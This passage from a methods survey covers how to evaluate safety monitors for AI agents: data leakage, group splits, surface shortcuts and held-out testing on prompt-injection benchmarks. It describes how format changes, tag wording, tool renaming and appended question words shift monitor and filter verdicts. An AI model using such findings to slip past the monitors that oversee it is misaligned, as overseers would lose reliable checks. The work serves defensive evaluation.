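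This is probably because an attacker's goal largely determines which tools the hijacked agent calls. If the runs are grouped by user task, a detector could still learn the pattern for "transfer money to this account" from one task and recognize it in another. That is fine if future attackers will have the same goals as past ones. The test set needs new attacker goals to support a claim about new attacks, and new user tasks to support a claim about new work.

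### Copies, near-copies, templates and repeated runs

Exact copies are easy to find. These are cases whose text is identical once trivial differences, such as session numbers, are removed. In a step-level benchmark, every step of a trajectory carries the same user request, so a random split of steps puts exact copies of most requests on both sides of the split.

Near-copies may differ in details, as when two models attempt the same task, or in language. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's SingGuard team, describes a guard that reads single requests or responses. One of the paper's benchmarks turns 562 English originals into 3,435 cases, mostly by translation, which makes about six versions of each original. If a guard always gives all six the same verdict, treating them as independent makes a confidence interval about 2.5 times too narrow.

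Shared templates are harder to spot because the cases may otherwise have little in common. Arp and colleagues examined methods that identify a program's author, using 1,632 source files that 204 contestants wrote for the same eight programming challenges. Since everyone solved the same problems, the methods could not succeed by recognizing the problem. But contestants copied personal templates from one file to the next, including code they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After retraining on files without that code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original, so the methods could learn more useful patterns when the unused code was not available. A group split could not have solved this problem, because an attribution method needs files by the same author in both training and testing. In such cases,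 evaluators have to remove the shared material from the files.

Running a monitor several times on one trajectory adds no new cases. Abbasi and colleagues repeated 500 calls to each of two versions of AlignmentCheck and got the same conclusion in 97% of the usable ones. *StepGuard* reports three evaluations of one fixed model, with standard deviations below 0.6 percentage points. These figures measure how stable the verdicts are, but not how the monitor would do on other trajectories or how much its score would change if its developers trained it again.

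### How researchers check for overlap

Several guard developers have searched for test cases that resemble their training data. Mou and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find the most similar training case for each test case in TS-Bench. They counted a test case as free of leakage if the similarity was below 0.9, where 1 means identical. In every comparison, at least 98.5% of test cases fell below that threshold.

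The result depends heavily on the cutoff. TS-Bench takes both training and test steps from ASB (Agent Security Bench), though from different domains. When Mou and colleagues compared user requests alone, 99.99% of the ASB test steps had a similarity below 0.9 to their nearest training request, but 59% were at 0.8 or above. Nobody has shown that 0.9 is the point at which similarity begins to affect a score. Within the training data, every step's request had a nearest neighbor at 0.9 or above, so a random split would have left nearly every test step with a close match in the training set.

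A bigger weakness is that Mou and colleagues compared only user requests and tool descriptions. They left out the proposed actions, their arguments and the results of earlier calls, where injected instructions appear. Two cases with unrelated requests could therefore contain the same attack and still pass the comparison.

TS-Guard's results are consistent with such an overlap. Its accuracy on the ASB steps was 95%, against 66% for the next best model. Its lead was 12 points on the AgentDojo steps and only three on the AgentHarm steps, neither of which came from datasets that supplied training data. The larger lead on ASB could come from shared attack wording or from familiarity with how ASB's steps are labeled.

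*StepGuard* applies the same embedding check and also measures how the overlap affects the score, which a similarity figure can't do. Its training data contained tools whose descriptions closely matched tools in the benchmarks, so the researchers removed every trajectory with a match above 0.9, leaving 2,814 of 3,000 examples, and retrained the model. The average F1 over four benchmarks barely changed, from 80.9 to 81.1. F1 rose by 4.2 points on AgentDojo steps and fell by 3.6 on AgentHarm steps, but with only one training run per version, these changes could easily be noise.

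Even this check can't detect a design shared by the training and test data. *StepGuard*'s data generator chooses tools and types of risk the way ATBench does, and ATBench is one of the benchmarks the researchers use to test the model. StepGuard's accuracy was 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.4's on ATBench but more than two points lower on each of the two other trajectory benchmarks. The shared design may have helped on ATBench, and it could do so even if no training trajectory resembled a test trajectory.

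Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, looked for verbatim overlap instead. They trained Tri-Guard, a guard that tells an agent to proceed, revise its plan or refuse, and counted how many sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens its training data shared with six groups of texts from ASB and AgentHarm. Short sequences overlapped, as they would in any two English texts, but no sequences were shared at *n* = 10 or *n* = 13.

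This rules out little beyond long copied passages. GPT-5.4 had rewritten the training tasks, and a thorough rewrite removes every ten-word match while leaving the task the same. For example, "Send the client list to this address" and "email our customer records to the following recipient" describe the same task but share almost no words. The six groups also covered tasks and tool descriptions but not the wording of the injections, which may be the easiest thing for a monitor to memorize.

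*SingGuard-NSFA* combines two precautions. The team wrote its main benchmarks with prompt templates and risk scenarios that it had not used for training, and then removed any test case that nearly duplicated a training case. To find duplicates it used MinHash, which breaks each text into a set of short overlapping pieces and estimates the similarity of two sets *A* and *B*:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

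MinHash applies several hash functions to every piece of a text and keeps only the smallest value from each function. The share of these minimums that two texts have in common estimates *J*, so a program can search millions of cases without comparing every pair in full. The method finds lightly edited copies but usually misses paraphrases, and it can't match an English case to its Chinese translation.

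The SingGuard team used separate templates for its training data and main benchmarks, but produced both with the same kind of pipeline and the same risk categories. Its largest guard had an F1 of 96.95 on its own benchmark of requests and 91.29 on cases adapted from other datasets. The published precision and recall suggest that the score fell because the safe cases from other datasets were harder, rather than because of leftover leakage. They imply that the guard's false-positive rate rose from 4% to 33%, while the rate for Llama Guard 3, which the team had not trained on either set, rose from 2% to 51%. An outside monitor is a useful control because a drop that it shares can't come from the first monitor's training data.

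### An algorithm for splitting by group

None of these checks covers every relation, so a better approach is to record how cases are related while making them. A group split can then proceed as follows:

1. For every case, record the task, the attacker's goal and wording, the template and original from which it was generated, the invented world or real code repository, and the session.
2. Link two cases if they share any of these features and the monitor will have to cope with new versions of that feature in deployment.
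3. Search for relations that the records miss. Compare requests, actions with their arguments, and tool results separately, using hashes for copies and multilingual embeddings for paraphrases and translations. Read some of the pairs near the cutoff before settling on it.
4. Put cases in the same group whenever a chain of links connects them.
5. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation and testing, while keeping the proportions of safe and unsafe cases similar.
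6. Find the nearest training case for every test case again, and read the closest pairs.
7. Lock the test cases away before anyone chooses features, writes prompts or sets a threshold.

The fourth step matters because two cases can be linked through a third. Suppose case A has the same user task as case B, and B contains the same injected text as case C. A and C may share nothing directly, but if A goes to training and C to testing, B will share either its task or its injected text with a case on the other side of the split.

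Chains can also join almost everything into one group. In a benchmark that pairs every user task with every attacker's goal, all the attacked cases are connected, so they can't be split by group. The developer can instead hold out some tasks and some goals, test only on cases where both are new, and train only on cases where neither is. If 20% of tasks and 20% of goals are held out, the test gets 4% of the cases and training gets 64%. The remaining 32% pair a new task with a familiar goal, or the reverse, so they can't go into either part, but they can serve as a second test.

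The seventh step applies to preprocessing as well as to the monitor. Arp and colleagues found that researchers often calculated word weights or embeddings from the entire dataset before splitting it, which leaks information about the test cases into training. Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data during collection and storing it apart until the final evaluation.

Removing duplicates from the test set, as the SingGuard team did, gives too little weight to actions that real agents repeat often, such as a harmless command they run thousands of times. It is safer to remove the matching cases from the training set, or to keep the repeats in the test set and report results for familiar and new cases separately.

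A group split also changes how much evidence a test provides. If a test has 16 tasks with 55 sessions each, the monitor's errors within a task will tend to resemble one another. With *m* sessions per task and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same task, the variance of the error rate is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 6.4, so 880 sessions provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. To account for this in their AgentDojo intervals, Abbasi and colleagues resampled 117 groups of runs, one for each user task, instead of individual runs. Adding tasks would have increased precision much more than adding runs of the same tasks.

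### Leakage without training

Leakage can also inflate a prompted monitor's test score. Examples in its prompt act as training cases, so the test set should not contain cases related to them.

Rewording a monitor's prompt to suit a test set can inflate its score considerably, even if no rewording improves the monitor. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 unsafe cases, and each has a true recall of 80%. Each measured recall has a standard error of four points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest measured recall will be about 87%. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer will still tend to report a prompt whose score was raised by chance.

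Thresholds create a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked trajectories in AgentDrift's training data. On the standard test, a logistic regression with ten features came close to that target, with a recall of 79.5%, but a recurrent network reached only 68.2%. The network has about 22,000 parameters and probably overfitted, scoring the attacks in its training data higher than it would score new ones. If the researchers had picked the threshold from the test scores, they could have reported the intended 80% and hidden the shortfall. Setting the threshold on a validation set, which is used for neither training nor the final test, avoids both errors.

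Pretraining is harder to control. Public benchmarks often put their cases and answers online, where they can end up in a language model's pretraining data. Before this became a common worry, Arp and colleagues warned that methods developed on well-known datasets implicitly use knowledge of the test data. They recommended adding experiments on more recent data.

AlignmentCheck scored higher on AgentDojo than on AgentDrift, but the two scores alone aren't enough to determine why. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, and Abbasi and colleagues caution that Meta may have refined the prompt with that benchmark in mind. AgentDojo may also have been in the pretraining data of the underlying model, Llama 3.3, which predates AgentDrift. Or AgentDrift may be harder, even for a monitor that shares a model family with the benchmark's generator.

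A better test compares the monitor's scores on old cases and on new ones of the same design. Developers can write the new cases after the release of the monitor's underlying model, changing the names, amounts, goals and wording. They should give both sets to the monitor and to a second monitor whose underlying model is older than the public benchmark. If only the first monitor does worse on the new cases, familiarity with the old ones is a plausible reason. If both do, the new cases are probably harder.

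*StepGuard* includes a partial version of this safeguard. After training, its researchers selected 100 recorded agent runs from an NVIDIA dataset, checked each by hand, and used none of them to tune the model or choose between versions. StepGuard was right on 82 (95% interval about 73% to 88%). Selecting the runs after training protects the result from tuning, but the underlying language model may still have seen them in pretraining. Ruling that out would require runs that did not exist, or were not public, when the pretraining data was collected.

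## Surface cues that give away the label

A group split tests a monitor on new tasks, but the monitor can still learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label but isn't what makes the action unsafe. In the version of RAS-Eval that Zavrak used, for example, one model produced all the attacked sessions, so signs of that model help predict the label on both sides of any split. A monitor that relies on a shortcut can pass a test with no leaked cases and then fail in deployment, where the cue no longer accompanies the harm.

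Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google Play. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%. In a dataset of network traffic, the recorded attack was so conspicuous that a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.968 for a set of neural networks.

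Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for surface cues that give away the label in three sets of agent data. They split each case *x* into a cue *z* and everything else needed to judge the action. The label *y* is 1 if the case is unsafe, and the monitor's decision *g*(*x*) is 1 if it blocks the action.

### Can a crude cue predict the label?

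The first check leaves the monitor out. It applies a rule *r* that uses only the cue, and compares the results with the labels:

predictability = *M*({(*r*(*zᵢ*), *yᵢ*)})

Here *M* is a measure such as AUROC or F1.

LinuxArena is a collection of agent sessions in live software environments, some of which contain attacks. After removing repeated traces from the public sample, Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 576 sessions with shell commands, 176 of them attacks. They ranked the sessions by average command length, treating shorter commands as more suspicious. This rule ignores what the commands do, yet its AUROC was 0.910 (95% interval 0.873 to 0.941).

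This kind of cue carried over to held-out environments. A logistic regression on short character sequences, trained on nine environments and tested on the tenth, had an AUROC of at least 0.900 in all ten cases. Command length still had an AUROC of 0.943 when all the sessions came from one model, so differences between agent models don't explain the result.

AgentDojo's attack templates wrap the attacker's instructions in a pair of tags containing the word INFORMATION. Among the 1,220 AgentDojo steps in TS-Bench, the tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones, so a rule that flags every step with the tags in its history catches all the unsafe steps. A slightly better rule also requires the tool's name to start with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete". The table compares these rules with the results that Mou and colleagues published for two real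 monitors on the same steps.

| Rule or monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags present | 100% | 37% | 0.69 |
| Tags and one of 11 verbs | 97% | 18% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% | 0.56 |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% | 0.86 |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose the verbs after inspecting the data, which favors their rule. Even so, a monitor can reach an F1 of 0.80 on these steps without understanding the user's request.

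A lookup table of tool names did better still, with an F1 of 0.901 when the split kept each session's steps together but mixed AgentDojo's four domains. The table gives each tool its most common label in the training data, and gives tools not seen in training the most common label overall. Of the 51 tools, 40 appear with only one label.

When the researchers held out a whole domain, the lookup's F1 fell to 0.495. Only 211 of the 1,220 test steps used a tool that had appeared in training. The lookup labeled the rest safe and so missed all 209 unsafe steps among them. Its F1 on the 211 steps with familiar tools was 0.797, but that score is misleading because the lookup flagged nearly all of them, whether safe or unsafe (137 of the 143 unsafe steps and 64 of the 68 safe ones).

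If controversial steps count as unsafe, every label in TS-Bench's AgentHarm steps matches the source subset. All 525 steps from the harmful subset are unsafe, and all 206 from the benign subset are safe. Even without seeing the subset's name, a monitor could get a perfect score by recognizing malicious requests and ignoring the agent's actions, so its score wouldn't measure whether it can distinguish dangerous steps from harmless ones within a task. Flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.836, though F1 also depends on whether each step or each session gets equal weight.

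A cue can predict the label without affecting a monitor's decisions. The monitor may not receive the cue, or may base its verdict on better evidence that accompanies it. For example, a session's average command length is known only once the session has ended, so a blocking monitor can't fully use it.

Some cues that predict the label are also legitimate evidence. An action that follows instructions from an untrusted web page deserves more suspicion than one the user requested, so a monitor should consider marks of untrusted origin. It should not rely on the exact word INFORMATION, since a real attacker has no reason to include it. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another, and recommend defining the system's objective in advance.

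### Do the monitor's decisions go with the cue?

The next check compares how often the monitor blocks cases with and without the cue, within a group *C* of otherwise comparable cases:

association = *P*(block | cue present, *C*) − *P*(block | cue absent, *C*)

Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the association with the AgentDojo tags on safe steps only. Every unsafe step has the tags, so including unsafe steps would have produced a large association even for a perfect monitor.

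Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model prompted to act as a monitor, blocked 239 of the 321 safe steps with tags but only two of the 547 without them. Its block rate was 74 percentage points higher with tags. The difference was 10 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and between 3.6 and 5.6 points for the other five monitors, including TS-Guard.

The association between tags and Haiku's blocks is a good reason to test Haiku further, but it doesn't establish what caused the blocks. The tags always come with an attacker's instructions, so a monitor that blocked most steps after finding such instructions would show the same association even if it ignored the tags. Steps with and without tags also differ in their requests and arguments.

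Comparing sessions that share a surface cue can help show whether a monitor relies on that cue alone. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70 attacks and 200 honest sessions in LinuxArena, and the researchers divided the sessions into four groups by command length. Within the groups, the monitor's AUROC averaged 0.896, compared with 0.607 for command length. The monitor was therefore doing more than ranking sessions by length.

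They also found 16 sets of AgentHarm steps in which the tool and arguments were identical but the labels differed. TS-Guard's average score was 0.92 for the unsafe versions and 0.41 for the safe ones, and the safe versions didn't score higher in any set. Tool names and arguments alone can't produce that difference, but the surrounding text could contain other shortcuts.

### Does changing only the cue change the decision?

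The most direct check is to edit the cue and leave the rest of the case alone. If *T*(*x*) is the edited case and the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, the flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes:

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*T*(*xᵢ*)) ≠ *g*(*xᵢ*)]

Many language models vary their answers even when the input stays the same. For these, Demirkiran and Ernstberger estimate the average change in the probability of a block:

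Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*P*(*g*(*T*(*xᵢ*)) = 1) − *P*(*g*(*xᵢ*) = 1)]

Random variation can inflate the share of verdicts that an edit seems to flip, but in Δ, random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If a monitor blocks a step with probability *p*, two identical calls disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.9, an edit with no effect would therefore seem to flip 18% of verdicts.

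The researchers chose 64 AgentDojo steps with tags, eight safe and eight unsafe from each domain, before running any monitor on the edited versions. They made four edits to each step:

- They replaced the word in the tags with UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT and kept the enclosed text.
- They replaced the tool's name throughout with a meaningless code, but kept its description and arguments.
- They made both of these changes together.
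- As a placebo, they changed only the spacing of the data format around the step.

Each monitor judged every version three times, for a total of 960 calls per monitor. Originals, edits and placebos were mixed together so that a gradual change in the service would not affect one version more than another. Haiku's results were as follows.

| Edit | Change in blocking (percentage points) | 95% range | Steps blocked less / more often |
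|---|---|---|---|
| New tag wording | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 | 6 / 0 |
| Meaningless tool name | +11.46 | 2.69 to 20.59 | 2 / 9 |
| Both | −2.60 | −8.99 to 2.99 | 5 / 2 |
| Formatting placebo | −1.56 | −6.78 to 2.78 | 2 / 2 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. It blocked 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the new tags and 76% with the meaningless tool names. The agent was doing the same thing each time, but Haiku's accuracy rose from 73% to 82% with the new tags and fell to 62% with the meaningless names. Subtracting the placebo's effect left changes of −6.77 points for the tags and +13.02 points for the names, and neither range included zero.

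This is good evidence that Haiku is sensitive to these edits, but it comes from only a few steps. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each step's change, gives a *p*-value of 0.03 for the tags and 0.07 for the tool names. The steps were not a random sample, and the researchers picked Haiku because it had the largest association.

The experiment also doesn't prove that Haiku relied on a shortcut. The new tags mark the text more clearly as untrusted, which could help a monitor recognize that the agent had correctly ignored it. A meaningless tool name removes information, and some extra caution about an unfamiliar tool is reasonable. No one unaware of the purpose of the edits checked whether the two versions of each step were equivalent.

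GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no effect in the same experiment. Its blocking changed by 0.00 points with the new tags and by 1.04 with both the new tool names and the placebo. Comparing single calls would have been misleading, because 6% to 7% of Luna's verdicts differed between original and edited steps, and about as many differed between identical inputs. The ranges still allow for effects of three or four points, but Luna's earlier association of 10 points was clearly a poor predictor of the effect of changing the tags.

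TS-Guard is an even clearer example of a monitor that doesn't follow a predictive cue. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a compressed copy that always gives the same answer to the same input. Changing the tags reversed the tag-and-verb rule's verdict on 42 of the 64 steps. It changed TS-Guard's verdict on three, one of them in the opposite direction from the rule's.

### One action, written three ways

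The format of a tool call can also act as a surface cue. Most step-level benchmarks use structured JSON calls with a named tool and separate arguments, but coding agents often do the same work by writing Python or shell commands. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote the AgentDojo and AgentHarm steps in TS-Bench in both forms. A program then parsed each version to confirm that the tool and arguments were unchanged, so the original labels still applied.

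They tested five guards built for agents, along with several general-purpose models. The table gives false-positive rates on the AgentDojo steps.

| Monitor | JSON | Python | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | 13% | 29% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 82% | 93% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| Safiron | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 1% | 1% |

TS-Guard's recall also rose by 6.6 points under the shell form, so part of the change came from TS-Guard blocking more in general. But its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe cases left unflagged, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. On steps from ASB, a dataset that also supplied some of TS-Guard's training data, the false-positive rate rose by 38 points.

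AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron normally judge whole trajectories or plans, so their high error rates on single steps may be weak evidence of how they perform in their intended use. TS-Guard and StepGuard are both step-level guards trained on JSON calls, but only TS-Guard was affected, so JSON training alone can't explain the problem. Five guards are too few to identify the cause.

A company that finds such a weakness may not need to retrain its monitor. For these rewritten calls, a forty-line parser can restore the JSON before the monitor receives it, which removes the effect completely. Such a parser would not work on arbitrary code, because finding out what a command does is much harder than reversing a known format.

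### Keywords in defences against prompt attacks

Researchers had found similar problems in prompt filters. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then built a test of 339 harmless prompts containing such words. Four open-source filters each wrongly flagged more than 40% of these prompts.

A high false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that contain attack words doesn't prove that the words cause it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, report that LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, flagged 9% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of harmless prompts with attack words. When they removed the attack words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point gap. The other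 38 must come from other differences between the two sets. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, removing the words eliminated 30 points of a 40-point gap.

Position can also be a cue, because attacks in training data often come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ to resist prompt injection. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, the model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The model was answering questions rather than monitoring an agent, but injected text also tends to appear near the end of an agent's history.

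Keywords can also make harmful text look safe. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word *w* was associated with a label *y* in a filter's training data:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*))

The measure is high for words that are both common and informative. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were question marks and words such as "What" and "How", because the safe examples were mostly questions and the harmful ones were mostly commands. Appending such words to harmful prompts made two filters accept more of those prompts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in filters for model responses. When the training data almost always labeled refusals harmless, wording typical of refusals changed the filters' verdicts much more than control sentences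 did.

Removing a cue's influence can cause new errors when the cue carries some real information. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the effect of keywords by shuffling the words in a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning, and subtracted that effect from the WildGuard filter's score. Fully correcting for the words associated with harm raised the filter's precision from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%, because some of its correct verdicts had depended on those words.

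*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Removing keywords lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful information should score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked nearly every pair of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, so the edit reversed the signal instead of just removing it. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary is safer than removing keywords, as the paper also recommends.

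### A procedure for finding shortcuts

Developers should start with simple baselines that try to predict the labels from argument length, number of steps, tool name, word counts and any metadata, using the same group split as for the monitor. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) recommends reporting these baselines beside every monitor score, along with their scores on randomly shuffled labels, which show how well a baseline can do by chance.

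If a baseline does well, the developers should find out how the cue got into the data and decide whether a monitor should use it. They can then report the monitor's score separately for cases with similar values of the cue, as with command length in LinuxArena. If the monitor does well only when sessions differ in length, its overall score is a poor guide to its performance on traffic where safe and unsafe sessions have similar lengths.

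The next stage is to edit one cue at a time and finalize the edits before anyone sees the monitor's verdicts on them. A parser can check that a reformatted call has the same tool and arguments. If an edit changes wording, people should compare the versions without knowing the monitor's verdicts or which version is the original. They should check that the action, its effect and the user's authorization are unchanged, and that neither version gives the monitor more relevant information than the other.

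Language models can do some of the checking, but they reject many good edits. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger turned tool calls into ordinary sentences for *ToolRosetta*, automatic checks rejected 185 of the sentences. A later review accepted 183 of those, often because the rejection was over something trivial like a final period. That review was also done by a language model, so it can't replace a human check. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) compared an automatic check with human judgment and also found it precise but conservative. A strict filter helps avoid wrongly faulting a monitor, but it may discard edits that would have exposed a real weakness.

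Each edit needs a placebo that reproduces its incidental effects. For an inserted attack word, the placebo could be a neutral technical word of similar length in the same place. For a call rewritten as code, it could be the original call with the code tool added to the list of available tools. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, adding the tool alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points. Without the placebo, they would have attributed this increase to the rewritten call.

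Developers should run the original, edited and placebo versions several times in mixed order, unless the monitor always gives identical answers to identical inputs. Repeating calls on the same cases is not a substitute for adding new cases. If 10% of verdicts differ between the original and edited versions, testing 64 independent cases with one call per version estimates the average change with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 960 cases.

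The test also needs edits that should change the verdict, because a monitor that blocks everything will pass any test that only checks whether its verdicts stay the same. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to choose between executing an action, asking the user about it and blocking it. One model wrongly executed only 0.08% of unsafe actions, but it recognized none of the cases in which it should have asked. Changing who authorized a call, as Ray did, is a good way to create pairs that require different verdicts. Developers can then report how often the monitor changes its verdict when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't.

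## Testing on unseen sources, domains and tools

Editing one cue at a time finds only the shortcuts a developer has thought of. Holding out a whole part of the data can expose others, because a cue that comes from one set of tools or one benchmark will often be missing from another. What to hold out depends on how the monitor's future cases will differ from its training data.

Suppose a company trains a monitor on sessions from its finance agents. The smallest change is a new task with familiar tools, such as reconciling an account the agents have not handled before. Developers can simulate this by keeping all runs of each task on the same side of the train-test split. If the company connects the agents to a new payment service, the monitor will see calls to a tool that was not in its training data. Developers can simulate this by holding out some tools from training. Extending the monitor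 to the company's personnel agents changes the tasks, the tools and the usual order of actions, so the matching test holds out a whole domain. The largest change is using the monitor on another company's agents, with different software, logs and attackers. The closest test uses a dataset that other people built in a different way.

Attacks can also change while the agents stay the same. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that was 100% accurate on a random split but 75.5% accurate on a test in which most attacks were of three types missing from its training data. The new types may not explain the whole drop, since 70% of the random split's test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

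### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the performance of malicious-prompt classifiers drops on a completely new dataset. These classifiers judge text sent to a language model, not an agent's actions, but the procedure suits any monitor with training data from several sources.

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary instructions and emails. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out. The classifiers are probes, in this case logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

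In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The result for dataset *Dᵢ* is

LODO*ᵢ* = *M*(*f*₋*ᵢ*, *Dᵢ*)

where *f*₋*ᵢ* is the classifier trained without *Dᵢ* and *M* is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the prompts into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Under cross-validation, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

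| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe wrongly ranked about one in 250 pairs of malicious and safe prompts under cross-validation, but one in 11 on held-out datasets. Fomin reports that AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165 across the four models, although the published scores for the smallest model imply a drop of 0.169.

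Poor ranking may not explain all of this. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only safe prompts, so AUROC can't be calculated for them individually, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. The pooled AUROC compares malicious prompts scored by one classifier with safe prompts scored by another. If one classifier gives generally higher scores, that can lower the pooled AUROC even when each classifier ranks well. But ranking did get worse on some datasets. The Llama probe's AUROC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and code.

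A developer can't correct a cross-validation score by subtracting eight points, because the drop varies too much. On one mixed dataset, jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it didn't. On another, safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The result also depends on the language model. With InjecAgent held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

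Leaving out one dataset is also a weak test if a similar one stays in the training data. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, accuracy averaged 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and 44.6% when all the harmful-request datasets were missing from training. For indirect injections, holding out the whole category made almost no difference (62.3% against 61.6%). Evaluators therefore need to know which sources are similar before counting them as separate tests.

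### What the probes had learned

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In a dataset with only one class, recognizing the source is enough to get every label right. But the average drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and safe prompts, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole problem.

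Fomin then looked for the features responsible. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a large set of features, of which only a few are active for any prompt, and researchers can often interpret these features by reading the texts that activate them most. For each feature *j*, Fomin compared its coefficient *wⱼ* in a probe trained on all the datasets with its coefficient when dataset *i* is missing:

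*rⱼ* = min*ᵢ* (*wⱼ*⁽⁻*ⁱ*⁾ / *wⱼ*)

This is the feature's coefficient retention. A value near 1 means that the probe relies on the feature about equally whichever dataset is missing. A value near or below 0 means that the feature's weight depends on one dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts with Llama 3.1 8B and 44% with Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

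Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap, the dataset that accounted for the most shortcuts, supplied nearly all the attempts to extract a password, so a feature that correctly recognizes such attempts would lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out of training. Fomin also found that deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, so these features alone don't explain the drop.

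Seven standard fixes did little to help. The table gives their effects on average accuracy for held-out datasets.

| Fix | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same with a weaker adjustment | −0.5 |
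| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and safe prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of injections and lowered it by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions barely reduced accuracy, so the targeted directions must also have carried information about attacks. This makes sense, since one way to recognize a dataset of injected emails is to notice the injections. Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively, but a developer who finds a large drop shouldn't expect a standard correction to remove it.

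### Measuring how many tools are new

Action monitors face a kind of novelty that prompt classifiers don't, because agents gain new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure it with tool coverage. If *V* is the set of tools that appear in the safe training trajectories and *a₁*, …, *a_N* are the tools called in the test set, then

κ = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*aᵢ* ∈ *V*]

Coverage is the percentage of calls that go to familiar tools. If an agent calls a familiar file reader 90 times and ten new tools once each, coverage is 90% even though 10 of the 11 tools are new.

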